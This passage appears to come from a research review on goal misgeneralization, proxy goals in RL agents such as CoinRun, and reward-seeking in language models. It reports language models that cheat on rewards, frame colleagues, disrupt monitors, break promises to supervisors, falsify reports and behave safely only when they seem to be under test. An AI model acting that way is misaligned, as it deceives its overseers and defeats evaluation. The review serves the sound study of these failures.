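| Olmo 7B, first | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

If a model frames a colleague 65% of the time but disrupts a monitor only 4% of the time, a single malicious goal would explain its behaviour poorly, unless the tests differ greatly in how easily they bring out malicious behaviour. Averaging the test results would hide the difference between these rates.

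Some of the misbehaviour did not come from cheating. Golechha and colleagues compared each model with a control that had identical training but no working exploits. The 32B model misbehaved significantly more than its control, but the difference was less clear for the 7B model because its control had also drifted towards misbehaviour. In the 32B model, the documents alone raised the average rate of misbehaviour before reinforcement learning began.

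*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, using a repaired version of the coding tasks as the control. Documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour did not prevent wider misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov used no documents and found almost no wider misalignment in models that cheated frequently. What a model learns from being rewarded for cheating evidently depends on the model and its earlier training.

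### Changing what the model thinks its grader wants

The most direct test of a single aim concerns reward-seeking, in which a model does whatever it believes its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested it by changing those beliefs. The method has three steps:

1. The researchers train one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents which claim that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. A second copy gets documents with the preferences swapped. The documents never describe how AI models behave.
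2. Both copies write code for the same tasks.
3. The researchers compare how often each copy uses a given style.

If $R_1$ is the rate at which the model uses the style when the grader supposedly prefers it, and $R_2$ the rate when users supposedly do, the measure is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. The researchers also compared the grader with OpenAI's leadership and with an invented EU law, and compared these other parties with each other.

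They applied this to four stages of a reinforcement learning run, without safety training, for OpenAI's o3 model. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the pull of the grader grew during training relative to that of every other party. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the later models were not just responding more to documents in general. But in two of the four main tests, the growth was small and the evidence was mixed.

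The effect also extended to honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then can't finish its task without that tool. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if they claimed that it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The change of belief therefore multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 68 for the late version and about 2 for the early one. A test about falsifying reports showed a similar pattern.

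It isn't clear whether this is goal misgeneralization. It would be if every grader in the run was correct, because the models would then have learned a wrong goal, pleasing graders, from a correct reward. If models could fool some of the graders, reward hacking probably contributed.

Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 that another organization had trained to cheat, so the reward was certainly flawed. In short Python tasks, switching the grader's supposed preference changed the coding style of the cheating-trained GPT-OSS-120b by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the change was 15 points after the training, compared with 2 for the original. Because the documents mention no exploits, the researchers infer that the models have a broad tendency to satisfy graders rather than a set of tricks.

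This seems to conflict with what Yudelson and Ivanov concluded about the same two base models. The results plausibly differ because the tests require different skills. A model that has read what the grader prefers only needs to act on it, while in the maze it had to discover the exploit first. The aim may be fairly general but visible only when the way to earn reward is obvious.

The method correctly identified the favoured party in models that the researchers had trained to please the grader or OpenAI's leadership, but a model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests. The o3 result comes from only one training run, and all 14 tests involve code. The extra training on documents might also change more than the intended belief.

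### When models recognize the test

A low rate of misbehaviour in a test is hard to interpret if the model can tell it is being tested. Golechha and colleagues found that telling one cheating model it was under evaluation reduced its misbehaviour more than telling it to act ethically, though the samples were small. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models trained with exploitable rewards learned, among other shortcuts, to appear safe only in situations that resembled tests.

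Such a model might have one goal for tests and another for everything else, or it might always try to please its grader and behave differently when it expects a different grader or none. Researchers can't tell which is true by observing the model in more situations unless they also know what it believes about each one. Partly for this reason, Højmark and colleagues put the preferences into training documents. When they stated the preferences in the prompt instead, some models recognized the conflict as a test and chose the answer they thought the evaluators wanted.

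Reward-seeking is also hard to remove with more varied training. Placing the coin halfway along a CoinRun level penalizes an agent that runs past it. But as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that correctly predicts its grader earns full reward on every training task, however varied. Such a model does what the designers want when the grader is right, but training also rewards it for following the grader's mistakes.

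## What does it show that a few counterexamples can remove a proxy?

When researchers placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the resulting CoinRun agent ran past it far less often than the agent trained without those levels. The two agents are different networks, so comparing them mainly provides evidence about training. The comparison may also suggest that the agent trained without those levels had only a weak tendency to run right, but that depends on why the added levels worked.

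### Was the proxy only a tie-break?

"Move right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward in training, so some bias in the network or the algorithm must have led the agent to learn "move right". If that bias was the only reason the agent learned the proxy, a few counterexamples should be enough to make it learn "get the coin" instead.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, provide a way to make this idea more precise. They model reinforcement learning as an idealized form of Bayesian inference over policies. Leaving out smaller terms, the learner comes to favour whichever policy has the lowest value of

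$$F \approx nG + \lambda \ln n$$

after $n$ episodes. Here $G$ is the policy's average regret, and $\lambda$ measures its complexity (roughly, how finely the network's weights must be tuned to produce it).

Suppose the proxy policy is simpler by $\Delta\lambda$ but loses an average of $L$ on each distinguishing level, and these levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training. If the policy that pursues the coin loses nothing, it overtakes the proxy policy when

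$$\frac{n}{\ln n} > \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\alpha L}$$

The agent eventually learns the intended objective if any share of training levels distinguishes it from the proxy, but a share ten times smaller requires somewhat more than ten times as many episodes. Without such levels, the agent learns the simpler policy however long it trains.

The cheese-on-a-dish results roughly fit this, because longer training lowered the share of counterexamples needed. But the measured thresholds are too coarse to test the formula properly, and PPO is not Bayesian inference.

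Elliott and colleagues also trained an agent in a gridworld with the cheese in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the rest. The agent first moved up and left about equally often. Later it headed for the corner region and took the cheese if it could do so on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret fell sharply and the estimated complexity rose. This is evidence that the corner policy was simpler than going straight to the cheese, since the estimate doesn't depend on which policy the agent learned first.

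However, a bias that breaks ties can also outweigh a good deal of evidence. In two of the gridworlds that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, agents kept pursuing the proxy until about 10% of training levels counted against it. The maze agents still favoured the corner when the region where cheese could appear covered the whole of many mazes. The 2% result therefore reflects how strong the bias was in one game relative to the evidence against it.

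A proxy may completely control an agent's behaviour even if training can easily change it. The original CoinRun agent reached the permeable wall 114 times and passed through it every time, so its tendency to run right was not weak in the ordinary sense.

### Preventing a proxy and removing one

Langosco and colleagues and Abdel Sadek and colleagues both varied the share of distinguishing levels, mixing them in from the start of training. Their results show that counterexamples can prevent an agent from ending up with a proxy, but not that they can remove one from an agent that has already finished training. The line between prevention and removal isn't sharp, because the agent that Elliott and colleagues trained acquired a corner proxy and then lost it within a single run of mixed training. The CoinRun agents trained with a few randomly placed coins may have gone through a similar phase,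 but the published results cover only the finished agents.

An established proxy could be harder to remove because a trained agent seldom tries anything else. The mixture model that Barzdukas and colleagues used for language models gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose an agent follows the intended policy a share $w$ of the time and the proxy policy otherwise, and the intended policy earns $d$ more reward on average. Their equations then give

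$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 2d\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

If the agent starts out using both policies equally often, the intended one reaches 90% in about $6.6/d$. If the intended policy starts at 1%, reaching 90% takes about $61/d$, or nine times as long. The same problem applies to real agents, which choose single moves rather than complete policies, because training can't reward an agent for turning towards the coin if it never does so.

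Armstrong and colleagues came close to testing whether counterexamples can remove an established proxy in CoinRun. They first trained their ACE agent on levels with the coin at the end, then on levels with randomly placed coins. The second stage was only a two-thousandth as long as the ordinary agent's training, yet the ACE agent got the coin clearly more often than the ordinary agent. An established proxy can therefore weaken quickly. But the coin was randomly placed in all the second-stage levels, not just 2% of them, and the agent learned from its own estimate of the reward.

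Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried to correct maze agents two thirds of the way through training:

1. An agent trained for 50 million steps with the cheese in a region around the upper right corner.
2. The researchers showed sample runs to GPT-4, a language model, and asked how the training might fail. In 80% of queries, it pointed out that the agent could not distinguish the cheese from its location.
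3. They recorded 158 runs in mazes with the cheese anywhere, asked GPT-4 which of two runs it preferred for 1,800 pairs, and trained a reward model on the answers.
4. The agent trained for another 25 million steps in the original mazes, using this learned reward.

For seven of the ten region sizes, the corrected agent earned more reward in mazes with randomly placed cheese than an agent trained with the ordinary reward for all 75 million steps. The researchers describe only one pair of agents for each size, so some of these gains could be due to chance differences between training runs.

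There was no gain when the cheese was always in the corner of the agent's training mazes. The counterexamples had influenced the reward, but the agent never trained on them. In its training mazes, going to the corner was the same as going to the cheese, so even a perfect reward could not have favoured one over the other.

Levels that simply leave out the proxy may not help much either. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on pictures in which the position of a small box often indicated the correct class, then continued training on 2,500 pictures without boxes. In one typical case, the classifier was right on 75.7% of new pictures without a box, but only 23.6% of those with a box in a random position. It still relied on the box when there was one, because nothing in the second stage had penalized this. Training with a large learning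 rate did remove this reliance, as did a method the researchers designed for the purpose.

Reinforcement learning agents behaved similarly in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. In 96 of the training pipelines, an agent trained for 3 million steps to reach one object, then for 3 million more to reach another. Agents kept valuing features of the first object even when the second object had none of them. The second stage never made an agent choose between the two objects, so valuing the first didn't reduce its reward. Earlier learning also affected what an agent learned next. If the two objects had the same colour, for example, the agent valued the new shape much less than it otherwise would. Adding the same levels early or late in training could therefore produce different agents.

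Even real counterexamples don't always remove a proxy everywhere. Mishra and colleagues gave shuffled maths questions to language models that had learned to choose option A, and some still chose A in other subjects.

For a direct comparison, researchers could take a fully trained CoinRun agent that runs right, continue its training with randomly placed coins in 2% of levels, and count how many of those levels it needs before it reliably goes for the coin. They would train a second agent on the same mixture from the start. If the first agent needed many more of those levels than the second, the published thresholds would underestimate how hard it is to repair an agent after training.

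### What varying one feature teaches

Varied levels may remove only the proxy that the researchers varied. A more hopeful interpretation is that they teach the agent the intended objective.

Suppose each level contains a coin, which gives reward, and a gem, which doesn't. In training, the coin is yellow and at the right-hand end of the level, and the gem is red and somewhere else. The agent goes to the object with the higher score. An object gets 1 point for being a coin, 2 for being yellow and 4 for being at the right-hand end. The researchers then train the agent further with the positions randomized, until position no longer affects the score, but keep the colours the same.

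| Test level | Original agent (coin score : gem score) | After training with random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow coin at the end, red gem elsewhere | 7 : 0, coin | 3 : 0, coin |
| Yellow coin elsewhere, red gem at the end | 3 : 4, gem | 3 : 0, coin |
| Red coin at the end, yellow gem elsewhere | 5 : 2, coin | 1 : 2, gem |
| Red coin elsewhere, yellow gem at the end | 1 : 6, gem | 1 : 2, gem |

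The retrained agent passes every test of position as long as the coin is yellow. More levels of this kind can't correct its reliance on colour, because they distinguish the intended goal from the proxy "go to the right-hand end" but not from the proxy "go to the yellow object". The retrained agent also fails when a red coin is at the right-hand end. The original agent handled this case correctly because it went to the right-hand end, but the retrained agent no longer does this and is misled by the colour.

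In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) proves that a simple linear classifier follows an additive rule like this one, and finds the same pattern in deep networks. In one experiment, networks classified photographs of birds in which both the background and a watermark usually matched the correct answer. Varying the background in training lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Varying the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. But varying either feature was still worthwhile, because it raised accuracy on the hardest type of picture from 66.5% to at least 85.8%. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, also warns that removing known shortcuts can lead models to exploit unknown ones.

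These results concern classifiers, but the yellow-line experiment shows that agents can have the same problem. Although the line's position varied in training, most agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

Nobody has reported a comparable test of the CoinRun agents trained with varied coin positions. Langosco and colleagues tested them only with new coin positions, as did Shah and colleagues.

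Giving these agents a choice between a red coin and a yellow gem would show whether their learning generalized beyond the one feature the researchers varied, the coin's position. An agent that chose the coin would probably have learned something closer to the intended objective. If it chose the gem, varying the position had only replaced one proxy with another. Researchers should also test a red coin by itself, because an agent that ignores it might not recognize it.

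### What the remedy assumes

If adding the right levels works, goal misgeneralization might be solvable in practice. In their version of this remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that designers can train the agent in distinguishing levels once they have identified them, and that the reward is correct in those levels. To identify the levels, designers must either know what to vary or use a search that finds it.

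Simulators and learned models of an environment can provide a very wide range of situations. But if none of the situations available before deployment distinguishes the proxy from the intended objective, another approach is needed, such as letting the agent ask an expert for help.

Errors in the reward can undo much of the benefit. Alavi measured a similar effect by swapping some birds for birds of the other class without changing the labels. When training varied the background but not the watermark, mislabelling 5% of the pictures reduced accuracy on the hardest type from 93.4% to 63.4%. Training that varied both features tolerated more errors. A plausible reason is that the watermark, if it has not been varied, still matches the label in a mislabelled picture, whereas the bird does not. Levels that give the wrong reward could likewise strengthen any proxy the designers have not varied.

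Designers also can't list every proxy in advance. Regret-based training addresses this problem well because it doesn't require knowing the proxy. If its search finds levels somewhat less bad than the worst, the theoretical guarantee weakens only in proportion. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the method to improve as AI systems become more capable, because more capable systems should be better at finding bad levels.

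But the designers still decide what can vary, even though they don't have to know the proxy. For example, if the generator and editing rules never produce a red coin, no search will reveal that the agent relies on the color yellow.

Some proxies are also hard to detect by changing one feature at a time. When Alavi trained classifiers on pictures with eight redundant shortcuts, randomizing one rarely changed the answer, because the other seven still indicated the same answer. Counting changed answers revealed none of the shortcuts in three of five runs, while measuring changes in the network's confidence revealed all eight. An agent with several proxies might likewise have no regret in any level that changes only one of them. Researchers looking for proxies should therefore record the agent's action probabilities as well as where it goes, and include levels that change several features at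 once.

Estimating regret is another weak point, as the failure of one regret-based method in keys and chests showed. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) reports that a new estimate, MNA, led to better performance in unfamiliar mazes, including a version with keys, than two existing estimates did. Better estimates should help, but higher performance in these mazes does not by itself show which goal an agent pursues.

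Regret-based training may be especially vulnerable to a faulty reward. An agent has high regret when it pursues the wrong goal, but also when it does what the designers want in a level where the reward is wrong. A search for high regret would select both kinds of level, and training on the second kind would teach the agent to follow the faulty reward. Checking a sample of the selected levels could reduce this risk. In the bird experiment, Alavi's method checked a sample of each type of edited picture and discarded the type that swapped the birds. Accuracy on the hardest type of picture was 98.2% with this check and 85.6% without it.

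### Does easy removal count against a single objective?

The 2% result is weak evidence that the original CoinRun agent lacked a coherent objective, because a coherent objective can be easy to change. A thermostat, for example, has exactly one target temperature at any time, even though turning a dial is enough to change it.

An agent with a single objective might work similarly. One part of the network would select a destination, and the rest would provide general skills for getting there. Training on a few levels with randomly placed coins could change the destination from the right-hand end of the level to the coin and leave the skills unchanged.

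An agent made up of habits could improve just as quickly. It might have learned to press right when the path is clear and to jump at obstacles. Training with random coins would then add new responses, such as jumping towards a coin on a ledge. Either kind of agent misses fewer coins as random coins become more common, so we can't tell from the failure rate whether an agent has a proxy goal or a set of habits.

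The existing evidence is mixed. The agent that Shah and colleagues trained with coins near the end collected coins anywhere, which fits a redirected objective, but the new levels may have looked familiar enough for habits to work. The gridworld agents that missed the cheese only in certain positions look more like collections of habits, though gaps in their skills could also explain the misses. The sudden drop in regret that Elliott and colleagues observed fits a redirected objective, but average regret doesn't show whether the agent's behaviour changed for all cheese positions at once.

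A more informative experiment would add counterexamples of one narrow kind and measure how far the change in behavior spreads. For example, researchers could take a CoinRun agent that runs right and continue training it with all the new coins on the ground in familiar scenery. They would save a copy of the agent at regular intervals and test each copy with coins on high ledges, behind the agent and in levels with new artwork. The original agent should already be able to reach all the test positions and cope with the artwork, so that a missed coin is unlikely to reflect a lack of skill.

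If training redirects a single objective, the agent should start going for coins in all these tests at about the same time. If training adds habits, the agent should first collect coins that resemble the new training examples, and other kinds later or never. If the agent starts going for coins in every level with familiar artwork but in none with new artwork, it more likely has context-dependent goals.
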